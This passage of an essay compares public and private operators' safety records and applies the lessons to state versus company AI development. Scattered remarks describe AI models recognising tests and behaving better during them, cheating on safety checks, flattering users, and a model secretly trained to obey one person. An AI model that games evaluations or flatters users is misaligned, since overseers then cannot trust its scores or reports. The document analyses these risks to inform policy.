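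Petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol are more harmful to health than COD, but the targets did not cover them, and their levels fell no faster at the borders than elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues conclude that officials worked on what the government measured. Average petroleum readings across all stations still fell by about two thirds, so this does not mean that officials let the other pollutants get worse, only that the extra effort at the borders went into the pollutant that affected promotion.

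Officials also focused on areas just upstream of monitoring stations, because a station records only the pollution that enters the river upstream of it. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang found that polluting firms just upstream of a station released 57% less COD than firms just downstream, and were 24% less productive. Local officials enforced the rules strictly on firms the central government tracked while the others went on polluting, according to UChicago's summary of the research, *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

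The river stations worked better than the death ceilings mainly because local officials did not produce the readings. A government that promoted the managers of its AI laboratory for good alignment scores would need outsiders to do the scoring. Unlike a river, a capable model may also recognise the test and behave better during it. The managers and the model could then both raise the score without making the system safer.

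### Prestige and symbolic dates

A prestige goal is one that a state values mainly because others will see it achieved. In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the political scientist Lilach Gilady applies to states an idea that the economist Thorstein Veblen used in 1899 to explain why rich people buy conspicuously expensive things. A high cost is part of the attraction, because poorer rivals cannot afford the same display. Her examples include aircraft carriers and very large scientific projects. A government seeking prestige will spend more on such a project than its practical value justifies and will favour the features that outsiders notice. Safety research is mostly invisible to outsiders, so it adds little prestige.

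States can also gain prestige from caution. Gilady includes peacekeeping among the expensive things states do for status, and Britain drew wide attention in 2023 by hosting the first international summit on AI safety. A public disaster is humiliating, but whether this makes a prestige project careful depends on how much time its leaders have.

A prestige project loses much of its value once an anniversary has passed or a rival has succeeded first, so a few more weeks of testing can remove most of the expected benefit. After Sputnik's success in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted another triumph for the fortieth anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November. Engineers prepared Sputnik 2 in about four weeks, and the dog on board, Laika, died of overheating within hours of launch. In the United States, the Soviet success turned a test flight of the new Vanguard rocket, the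 first with all three stages live, into a public attempt to launch a satellite. On 6 December the rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras.

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing the first test of the R-16, a long-range missile, and its leaders wanted a success before the November anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the country's missile forces, was in charge. After crews had filled the missile with corrosive fuel, they found leaks and electrical faults. Draining it would have meant weeks of delay, so they made repairs on the pad while it was fully loaded. On 24 October an electrical signal started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the tanks below. Estimates of the death toll range from 74 to more than 120.

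Nedelin was sitting near the missile and was among the dead. He shared the danger with his crew but still put the schedule first, perhaps because he thought an explosion unlikely or felt he had to set an example. His case does not fit the claim that officials take risks only because other people bear the harm. The missile also had a military purpose, so prestige was only part of the pressure. To protect its reputation, the state announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and it did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989. The next R-16 flew about three months after the accident.

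### Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The air temperature at launch was about 2°C.

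The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that pressure to keep to the launch schedule had contributed to it. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. It had already postponed Challenger's flight several times, and the crew included a schoolteacher whose trip had attracted great public interest. The commission found no evidence that the White House had demanded a launch in time for the President's annual address on the evening of the launch.

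In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to meet the schedule. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they studied the damage, judged it acceptable and recorded their reasons, and the next flight returned safely. They came to expect damage that had once alarmed them, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She also argued that the engineers' case against launching, made the evening before, was weak by NASA's own standards because they had few data on cold launches and could not show a clear link between temperature and damage.

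Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, blamed the company's managers for giving way to NASA, their customer, with which Thiokol was then negotiating a new contract. Vaughan does not deny that such pressures existed, but she thinks they had become part of what everyone at NASA regarded as normal work, so nobody had to choose consciously between their career and the crew's safety. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her view. Foam had often struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and managers had again come to treat the damage as routine, even though the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier had given them good reason to be careful.

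If Vaughan is right, changing who gets promoted will not be enough, because people cannot respond to a danger they no longer recognise. Bringing in outsiders who have not grown used to the problem would help more. Her account applies to AI with little change. Developers already know that their models cheat on tests, and each release that does little harm makes that level of cheating seem more acceptable. Private developers are as prone to this as a state laboratory would be.

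### Chernobyl

In Soviet reactors of the type used at Chernobyl, pressing the emergency stop could briefly increase the power if operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods, because the rods had graphite tips. Physicists observed this effect in 1983 at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers informed other organisations and proposed changes, but nobody had carried them out by April 1986. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad had already exposed a related instability, but the authorities had kept the details of the accident from staff at other plants.

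On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were trying to complete a safety test that had failed in earlier years. They broke some of their instructions and let the reactor reach the condition in which a design fault became dangerous. When they pressed the emergency stop, the reactor exploded. The instructions had not warned them that this could happen.

People had several career reasons to stay silent about the fault in the reactor's design. Correcting it would have meant admitting an error by the country's leading nuclear scientists. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who headed the institute responsible for the reactor's science, was also president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Plant managers had little standing to question the design, and secrecy kept them from learning what others knew. The first Soviet report to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the operators. In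 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director and two of its senior engineers to ten years each, but none of the designers stood trial.

In 1992 the agency's safety advisers revised the first account and placed much more of the blame on the design. They also reported that specialists widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. This sounds more like Vaughan's account of NASA than a calculated gamble with other people's lives. But the secrecy is harder to explain without incentives, because an honest mistake about a reactor's behaviour would give nobody a reason to hide an accident from people who operated the same type.

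Once the danger was public, the Soviet authorities modified the remaining reactors within a few years, including their control rods and fuel. They had known of the fault for three years before the accident and could have made these changes then.

### Officials who are too careful

Critics of drug regulation describe the opposite problem. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that injures people, journalists can find the victims and Congress can question the officials who approved it. If it delays a drug that would have saved lives, the people who die usually do not know that the drug would have helped them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore ask for too much evidence. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he knew of no case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

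In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared drug approvals before and after a 1962 law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year to about 16, and he concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists replied that innovation had already been slowing and that the law had kept out drugs that deserved to be rejected. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

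The FDA's history also shows that officials can earn credit for preventing a disaster. In 1960 and 1961 its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. People could see what she had prevented because it had happened in other countries. If an AI disaster struck one country and spared a more careful one, the careful country's officials might get similar recognition, but only if the disaster was small enough for some countries to escape.

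How cautious officials are also depends on what the public can see. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon announced quicker procedures for life-threatening diseases. From 1992 companies paid fees to fund reviews, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If they are right, deadlines made the FDA less cautious, although critics had long accused it of being too cautious.

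### Which pressure wins

For an official who thinks only of a career, an extra delay for safety is worthwhile if

cut in risk × chance that people see the harm × chance that they trace it × weight on the time it happens × blame > cost of delay

The cut in risk is the official's own estimate. The next three terms are fractions between 0 and 1 that are multiplied together, so a danger that scores low on all three almost disappears from the calculation. The official counts 73% of the blame if each fraction is 0.9, but less than 3% if each is 0.3.

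| Harm | Can people see it? | Can they trace it to a decision? | How soon? | Weight officials gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries from an approved drug | Yes | Yes | Often within a few years | Heavy |
| Deaths while a drug awaits approval | Rarely | Rarely | At once | Light until patients organised |
| Cancers from nuclear fallout | Only in statistics | Hardly ever for one person | Decades | Light |
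| A reactor explosion | Yes | To the operators sooner than to the designers | Years after the design | Light among the designers |
| A shuttle breaking up | Yes | Yes | Minutes | Too light, because managers thought it unlikely |

How much the prospect of blame deters officials depends on their own estimate of the risk, as the space shuttle shows. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Managers who believed the lower figure would have had little reason to delay a launch, even if they were certain to be blamed for a disaster.

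Alignment faults fall at both ends of this scale. When a model insults a minister in public or breaks into another company's computers, the harm appears quickly and people know whose model did it. Officials would probably work hard on such faults, and might be too slow to release useful systems. A flaw in a model's goals that becomes dangerous only two or three generations later is invisible at first. By the time it did damage, many teams would have contributed to the model, and the official who had skipped the tests would probably have another job. The fallout cases are a better guide than the FDA to how a state would treat this kind of fault. Officials would usually spend on the faults that people notice, as the Chinese officials did with COD, and report that alignment was going well.

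The incentives would be worse in a secret project, because secrecy removes most of the blame but leaves the deadlines in place. An official also has less to fear when the whole government wanted speed, since a superior who set the deadline has reason not to ask who skipped the tests.

### Careers and prestige inside companies

Company managers have these motives too, and Holmström's model was originally about them. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 article, and about 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety work whose benefits come years later is as easy to cut.

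Companies have symbolic dates too. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. Engineers in companies and government alike want the prestige of building the most capable model.

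Company managers face some pressures that officials usually escape. An executive who holds many shares loses money if an accident ruins the company, whereas an official's salary and pension normally survive a failed project. But company managers and NASA officials both took part in the decision to launch Challenger, and the managers at NASA's contractor Thiokol gave the approval that the officials wanted.

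## How public and private operators compare on safety

Both state laboratories and companies have reasons to neglect safety, and theory does not clearly show which will neglect it more. To find out, economists and political scientists have compared public and private operators that do the same job, such as generating electricity or supplying drinking water.

### Cost cuts that a contract cannot forbid

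Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a company to do it. No contract covers everything. For example, a prison contract can fix the number of meals a day, but it cannot define exactly when a guard may use force.

In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i). The contract forbids neither. The best choice for society satisfies

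c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private owner needs nobody's permission to cut costs and keeps the whole saving, so the owner stops at c′(e) = 1 and ignores the damage. To be paid for better quality, the owner has to negotiate with the government and gets half the gain, so ½β′(i) = 1. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and may lose the job to someone who can carry out the same ideas. If λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on the manager staying, the manager chooses

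(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

Private owners therefore cut costs too much, while public managers take the damage into account but put too little effort into everything. Suppose that effort e saves 4√e million dollars, effort i adds 4√i million dollars of value, and each dollar saved does a fixed amount of damage. The table shows the net gain to society.

| Damage per dollar saved | Private owner | Public manager who is hard to replace (λ = 1) | Public manager who is easier to replace (λ = 0.5) |
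|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 6.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 50 cents | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 90 cents | −0.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Hart and his co-authors assume that the damage from cost cuts never exceeds the savings, though they note that the opposite case is easy to analyse. Skipping a safety test on a dangerous AI model could do more damage than it saves. If each dollar saved did $5 of expected damage, the private owner would leave society $33 million worse off, while the public manager would cut nothing and leave it $3 million better off.

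This result depends on an official who approves changes exactly as the public would want. If the official counted only a tenth of the damage, public ownership would lose about $5 million, which is still much better than the private result. But the private owner in the model counts none of the damage, whereas a real company would count some of it because of lawsuits and lost customers.

The evidence on prisons was thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. ESMOR, a private company, won a contract to detain immigrants in New Jersey partly by planning to pay low wages. When a riot broke out there in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay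 phone. The immigration service had failed to enforce the contract, so private provision can also suffer when officials are weak.

Hart and colleagues favour private companies for making weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is valuable. They favour state control of the armed forces, because a company that owned nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency to extract money. The government might be able to act against the company only after a clear breach of contract, whereas it can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason. An advanced AI system resembles a weapon in that a contract can specify its score on a coding test, but it resembles the armed forces in that nobody yet knows how to write an enforceable clause about its goals.

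The model assumes that public managers are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes public managers' weaker incentives to the soft budgets that Kornai described. The difference matters for AI because a leading researcher may be hard to replace in either sector.

### When strong incentives reward the wrong effort

Weak incentives can themselves be useful. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, use the example of teachers, whose pupils' test scores depend on

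ability + f(g) + γf(b) + luck

Teachers can put in good effort, g, which increases what pupils know, and bad effort, b, such as drilling pupils for the test, which raises only the score. The parameter γ measures how effectively bad effort raises the score. Teachers want a reputation for ability, as in Holmström's model of career concerns, so any reward for high scores encourages both kinds of effort.

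When bad effort works well, society would be better off with weaker rewards for teachers, but a competitive market will not provide them, because parents pay more for teachers who seem able. A private school can make individual results harder to see by having teachers work in teams, but an owner who can still tell who raised the scores will be tempted to reward those teachers secretly.

A government may be able to keep rewards weak. If a politician's ability has no effect on test scores, inflating the scores does not improve the politician's reputation. Even if ability has some effect, voters cannot easily distinguish it from events that affect every school at once. Politicians may also lose office for unrelated reasons, which makes future credit worth less to them.

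The last of these effects is easy to calculate. In the private market, teachers work until

f′(g) = (1 − δ(1 − β)) / (δβ)

where δ is the weight they give to next year's rewards and β now measures how much one year's score changes their reputation. For a politician with a chance π of surviving unrelated scandals each year, δπ replaces δ. Suppose δ is 0.9, β is 0.6, π is 0.75 and f(x) is 2√x. Both good and bad effort are then 57% lower under government. Society is still better off if γ is above about 0.66, that is, if bad effort raises scores at least two thirds as well as good effort does.

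AI safety tests may have a high γ, since models can cheat on them and developers can train models to do well on known tests. A state laboratory with little to gain from a good score would have less reason to inflate it. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that government does worse than the market when politicians can raise the overall result and gain standing from it. This would apply to a minister who had promised the world's best model.

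### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The most direct evidence on compliance comes from Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments*, which compares public and private operators under two American laws. The Clean Air Act limits pollution from facilities such as power plants and hospitals, and the Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water and requires utilities to test for them.

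Some researchers expected public operators to break the rules more often than private ones, even where the equipment needed to comply costs the same. A company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. A public agency also has less to lose by breaking the rules, since it seldom has competitors who could take its customers and often has political allies who can win it an exemption. Regulators have less reason to punish it, because taxpayers would pay the fine and the regulator could not credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town.

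The Clean Air Act sample covered 3,102 power plants (346 public) and 1,009 hospitals (186 public) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water sample covered all 4,277 American water utilities serving at least 10,000 people (3,797 government-owned) from 2010 to 2013.

To separate the effect of ownership from other causes, the researchers controlled for differences between states and years, past violations, and local income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up. For air pollution, they also controlled for inspections and whether a facility was a major polluter. For water, they controlled for the utility's size and age, whether it used groundwater, and whether it bought its water from another supplier.

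Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with air rules in a given year, and 20% more likely to have high-priority violations, which are serious and often persistent. When they broke the rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine them. Compared with private water utilities, public ones had 14% more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples.

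The absolute differences behind these percentages are small. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year and about 5% had high-priority violations, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each figure. For water utilities, the gap in health violations was 0.02 a year, or one extra violation for every 50 utilities. A facility's history predicted compliance far better than its ownership did. A plant or hospital that had been out of compliance the year before was 52 percentage points more likely to be out of compliance again.

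Some of the findings are also fragile. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility in the air data, the gap between public and private was no longer statistically significant. Of the three differences in punishment they estimated, only the one in fines was significant. They argue that their data cover nearly every regulated facility, so the gaps are real in that population even where they are not statistically significant. That argument is reasonable for describing these facilities, but less so for predicting how another industry would behave.

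Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that the results did not by themselves make a case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. Teodoro and Konisky's (2015) policy brief, *Environmental Regulation*, lists subsidies for compliance, stronger political leadership and more openness as other possible remedies.

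### Studies that found smaller or opposite differences

Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, used data on every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003, including the small ones that Konisky and Teodoro left out. Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro dispute this because they think the earlier analysis shows several differences between public and private systems and broadly agrees with theirs once the methods are made comparable.

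Wallsten and Kosec found that water systems had fewer violations where there was more benchmark competition, meaning that people could compare a system with others. Contaminant levels are harder to fake than test scores, so comparison probably does more good for water systems than for the teachers in Acemoglu's model. A government with a single national AI laboratory would have nothing at home to compare it with.

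Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, agree with Konisky and Teodoro that public water systems commit more health violations, but find that they commit fewer monitoring and reporting violations. The two studies conflict on the measure that Konisky and Teodoro consider the better sign of how managers behave, since a polluted river can cause a health violation that no manager could have prevented. This conflict is important for alignment, where the main question is often whether a developer looked for a fault at all.

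The evidence on waste water is also mixed. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016, according to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. City sewage works broke pollution limits more often than private facilities but reported more carefully. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones.

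Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but they found no significant effect at private facilities. One possible reason is that a public manager who has struggled to get money for repairs can show politicians the regulator's order, which might change the budget more than a fine changes a company's profits. But the sample had fewer than half as many private facilities as government ones, which makes an effect at private facilities harder to detect.

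City sewage works also faced enforcement more often than private facilities did, but other government facilities got less attention. So regulators do not always go easy on other public bodies, and public bodies may respond well when regulators act.

### Reactors and coal mines

Accidents in more dangerous industries are a closer comparison for the concern about AI. After American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers, which sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared safety at reactors that changed hands with safety at those that did not, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse at the reactors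 that changed hands, and it improved on some measures.

An unplanned shutdown stops an independent producer's income, so the new owners had a commercial reason to prevent the faults that cause one. A utility with regulated prices was more likely to recover its costs from customers. Still, most of the sellers were private utilities with shareholders, so Hausman's results are more about the strength of profit incentives than about state versus private ownership. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept inspectors at every plant, whoever owned it, so a company that skipped a test would have had to hide that from them.

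Death rates in Chinese coal mines seem to favor state ownership. Official figures for the mid-2000s show about one death per million tonnes of coal in the large state-owned mines, but more than five in township and village mines. The state mines had better machinery, better-trained workers and often better coal seams. Many of the small mines were illegal or short of capital, and private contractors ran many that local governments formally owned.

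Part of the gap may come from measuring deaths by the tonne. Suppose miners at both kinds of mine face the same one-in-a-thousand risk of death each year, but a state miner digs 1,000 tonnes a year and a township miner digs 200. The state mine then has one death per million tonnes and the township mine has five. Local officials also had reason to under-report deaths, because their promotion could depend on the number.

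Large state mines in China still had terrible accidents. Gas explosions killed 166 miners at Chenjiashan in November 2004 and 214 at Sunjiawan less than three months later. American mines, nearly all private, had only two or three deaths per hundred million tonnes of coal in those years, although much of that coal came from safer surface mines. Regulation, equipment and geology together mattered more than who owned the mine.

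### Small violations and rare disasters

It is unclear whether routine safety failures, such as a water utility missing a sample, predict catastrophic ones, such as an AI developer causing a disaster. Operators may follow routine rules well and still misjudge a danger they have never met, as the managers of the space shuttle did. But persistent small violations may also show that an organisation has stopped paying attention. To know which is more common, researchers would need to observe disasters as well as violations, and disasters are rare.

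Suppose a private AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a state developer has half that chance. Over ten years, five private developers would have a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe, and five state developers would have a 97.5% chance. Their safety records would almost certainly not show which group was safer.

Nuclear power has a much longer record, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, but only three well-known disasters at commercial power plants. Private companies ran Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima in Japan, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl. Three accidents are too few to show whether public or private operators are safer, even before allowing for differences in reactor design, regulation and years of operation.

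Researchers also cannot assign owners at random. Public hospitals often treat poorer patients, and governments may end up with water systems that no company wants, which would make public operators look worse than they are. The Chinese state had many of the country's best coal mines, which would make it look better than it was. Statistical controls adjust only for differences researchers can measure. A government that took over AI development might choose the most capable company or one in trouble, and its later safety record would partly reflect that choice.

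The private operators in these studies are also a poor match for AI companies. Konisky and Teodoro expect companies to comply more readily because they can charge customers for the cost. But a frontier developer that tests for longer than its competitors cannot count on recovering the cost this way unless a rule binds them all. Its incentives may therefore be worse than those of a private water company, which often has a local monopoly and prices set by a regulator. The finding that private operators in the United States comply slightly better should count for less where AI developers are racing.

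### One agency regulating another

All the American facilities in these comparisons had an outside regulator that set limits, carried out inspections and published the results. In a 1977 essay, "Can the Government Regulate Itself?", James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that a government can regulate its own agencies in the same way. They observed that agencies have allies in legislatures and the courts and can often obtain exemptions. They concluded that people who want more regulation might do better to leave daily management to private companies.

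The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, became a common example of a public operator that resisted regulation. It wanted to finish the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1978. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act the following year. A private company can also lobby for an exemption, but it cannot as easily present its project as government policy.

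Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, attribute the difficulty of regulating public bodies to factors including politics, law, lack of money and psychology. They report that public bodies accounted for two thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. Governments also own most of the large facilities (71% in Earnhart and Jacobson's sample), so that share alone doesn't show that public operators break the rules more often. Davies and Probst do say that public bodies were more likely to be in violation, but they warn that the data are poor.

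The law can prevent a regulator from fining a government operator even when the violation is obvious. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity. Congress allowed such fines for hazardous waste later that year. By then, the nuclear weapons complex had largely supervised itself for decades.

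A secret military AI project might have no outside regulator, and the public would then have no violation data to judge it by. Self-supervision can work, however. The US Navy runs its own reactors under a special office, without licences from the civilian regulator, and reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. The office's director serves an eight-year term, which gives them more reason to care about faults that take years to appear. The Navy compiled this safety record itself, but a serious release of radiation would be hard to hide in foreign ports.

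The Soviet navy was also state-run and secretive. It had fatal reactor accidents on the submarines K-19 in 1961, K-27 in 1968 and K-431 in 1985.

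## What state ownership would change for AI developers

Public and private owners of a water utility mostly want the same thing, a service that works. But governments may want advanced AI for purposes no company has, such as military power, so records of routine compliance are not enough to show how a state would handle it.

### Lovely's article and the replies

In early 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely published a cover story on AI in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He described a conflict between trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable and civil society groups whose values often clash with profit, and summed it up as "capitalism versus humanity". His later book, *Obsolete*, takes a similar view of the industry. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) discusses the book.

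In an online discussion of the article, Grunewald objected that the pressure to build AI is not unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States did. He took the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the Chernobyl explosion as signs that it had been no safer than capitalist countries. He added that the Chinese state pushes AI forward for security, control and growth, and would do so without markets.

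Lovely replied that companies try to maximise profit, whereas governments have to balance many aims, including stability, growth, military advantage and popular support. A company that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages, but a government that allows this might gain growth and military strength while losing stability and votes. Lovely therefore expected companies to pursue AGI far more aggressively than governments. He also thought governments were more likely to pay for reducing existential risk, since companies tend to pass such costs on to society. But he acknowledged that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a point like Grunewald's in an interview with him, and said that his own article described the present system without claiming much about others.

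Another commenter argued that markets would build AI faster because progress depends on buying computers, and people who own computers keep the income from them. A planned economy could in theory spend a fifth of its GDP on computing, but the officials who chose to do so would gain little more from it than anyone else. The commenter saw this mostly as a point in capitalism's favour, but noted that someone who fears rapid progress could conclude the opposite. Another reply agreed that capitalism is faster but doubted that the difference is large enough to make the economic system the main issue.

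### Testing the premises

The claim about speed is the best supported. Every company now at the frontier answers to private owners, and no government has trained a model that matches theirs. Slower progress also has some safety benefit, because it gives alignment researchers more time. But a state that is slow because its officials have weak incentives may also be slow at alignment research, in which case the extra time would achieve less.

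Lovely is right that a cabinet balances many aims, but it would hand the running of the laboratory to an agency or a military command with one main task. Wilson's admirals and intelligence officers show how little attention such bodies give to anything else. Ministers would balance the aims only when they stepped in, which they are most likely to do once something has visibly gone wrong.

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence, although no treaty yet required it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Nixon's decision supports Lovely's argument, since a head of government gave up a dangerous technology while a rival still had it. But the decision was easy, because his advisers thought that germ weapons added little to the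 power of a country with nuclear missiles, and that developing them might help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing. Few governments think AI would add so little to their power.

Grunewald's Soviet examples are also less decisive than they look. A high share of GDP spent on research shows how much the Soviet state wanted technology, but not how carefully its laboratories worked. Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk happened in a dictatorship that could hide accidents from its own engineers, so they are weaker evidence about a state with a free press. Lovely also doesn't want a Soviet economy. He wrote elsewhere that almost no socialists he knows want one, and he listed alternatives such as workers' seats on company boards, cooperatives and letting residents decide part of a public budget. Of these, board seats are the most relevant to AI developers, since they would give a say to staff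 who notice a fault and worry about it. But staff also have jobs and shares that depend on the next release, and the owners of hijacked computers would still have no seat.

The premise about externalities fails mainly because officials set the safety budget, and they would personally lose little in a disaster. Lovely's claim is most clearly true after a disaster, when governments do pay the costs, as the United States is doing at Hanford.

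China doesn't clearly support either side. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, which supports Grunewald. But Lovely had seen claims that the Communist Party cares less about AGI than about narrower tools, such as facial recognition, that help it keep power. China is good evidence that a state can press for AI for its own reasons. But the best Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so China isn't yet much evidence about how a state would behave if it trained the leading models itself.

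### Problems of technology and problems of capitalism

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, offers a way to sort these arguments. A model that mixes up facts or can be fooled by a simple trick has a technological problem. Who pays for its electricity and who receives the gains are questions about incentives in a capitalist system. In their example, the same AI assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four.

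Models cheat on automatic checks because the checks are imperfect, and a state laboratory that trained models the same way would produce the same cheating. State ownership could change only how hard the developer looked for cheating and how long it would wait for a fix. It would not provide a way to align very capable systems if nobody has yet found one.

The two kinds of problem sometimes overlap. Sanders and Schneier class flattery, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please people this way. A fault can be technical in origin and persist because it helps sell the product. A public developer with no customers to please might well do better on such faults, unless it is under pressure to please a minister.

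Sanders and Schneier want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. They also want governments to tax and redistribute the profits, enforce antitrust law and make directors responsible to more people than the majority shareholders. None of these measures requires public ownership. Requiring directors to consider the interests of people outside the company would reduce the externality if courts could enforce it, but judges would struggle to decide how much care is enough, as they do in negligence cases. Stronger antitrust enforcement might make a race more dangerous, since in most of the racing models danger increases as the number of competitors rises from one to two or three.

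According to the essay, popular proposals such as a pause in research or federal screening of new models miss the social problems behind the technology. Its goal is to steer AI towards the public benefit without slowing it. That makes sense if the main harms are job losses, pollution and the concentration of wealth. It is harder to justify if a model might do serious damage by itself, because distributing the profits fairly would not make the model safer, and steering it may take more time than competition allows.

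### One government project or several companies

Some Americans want the government to build AGI itself. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take over the work by 2027 or 2028 because companies could not protect their models from foreign spies.

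*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from the British nonprofit Forethought, compares a single project with several. The clearest advantage of a single project is that it would have no domestic competitor to race. Forethought thinks this advantage may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete and because regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Merging them would also remove some good effects of competition, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors.

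Putting all Western computing power into one project could lengthen or shorten the lead over China. The project might finish sooner, and a longer lead would leave more time to slow down near the end. Suppose the United States starts nine months ahead and a merger saves it six, for a lead of 15 months. If China responds by merging its own developers and saves four months, the lead falls to 11. If the American project then loses three months to bureaucracy, the lead falls to eight, shorter than before the merger. Forethought also notes that a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to use its lead to slow down.

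Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract attacks earlier. A very large project could even have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several developers, the staff of one have the expertise and a motive to expose wrongdoing at another. With a single project, few outsiders could tell whether somebody had secretly trained the model to obey a particular person. The public would also have less access to advanced AI, since no competitor would be trying to sell it to them. The designers of a single project could let outside companies sell services based on its models and could limit its legal powers. But Forethought notes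 that a powerful project could abandon these policies, whereas separate companies have to compete. Its best guess is that a single project is probably bad on balance, but it calls the question very uncertain and its note rough.

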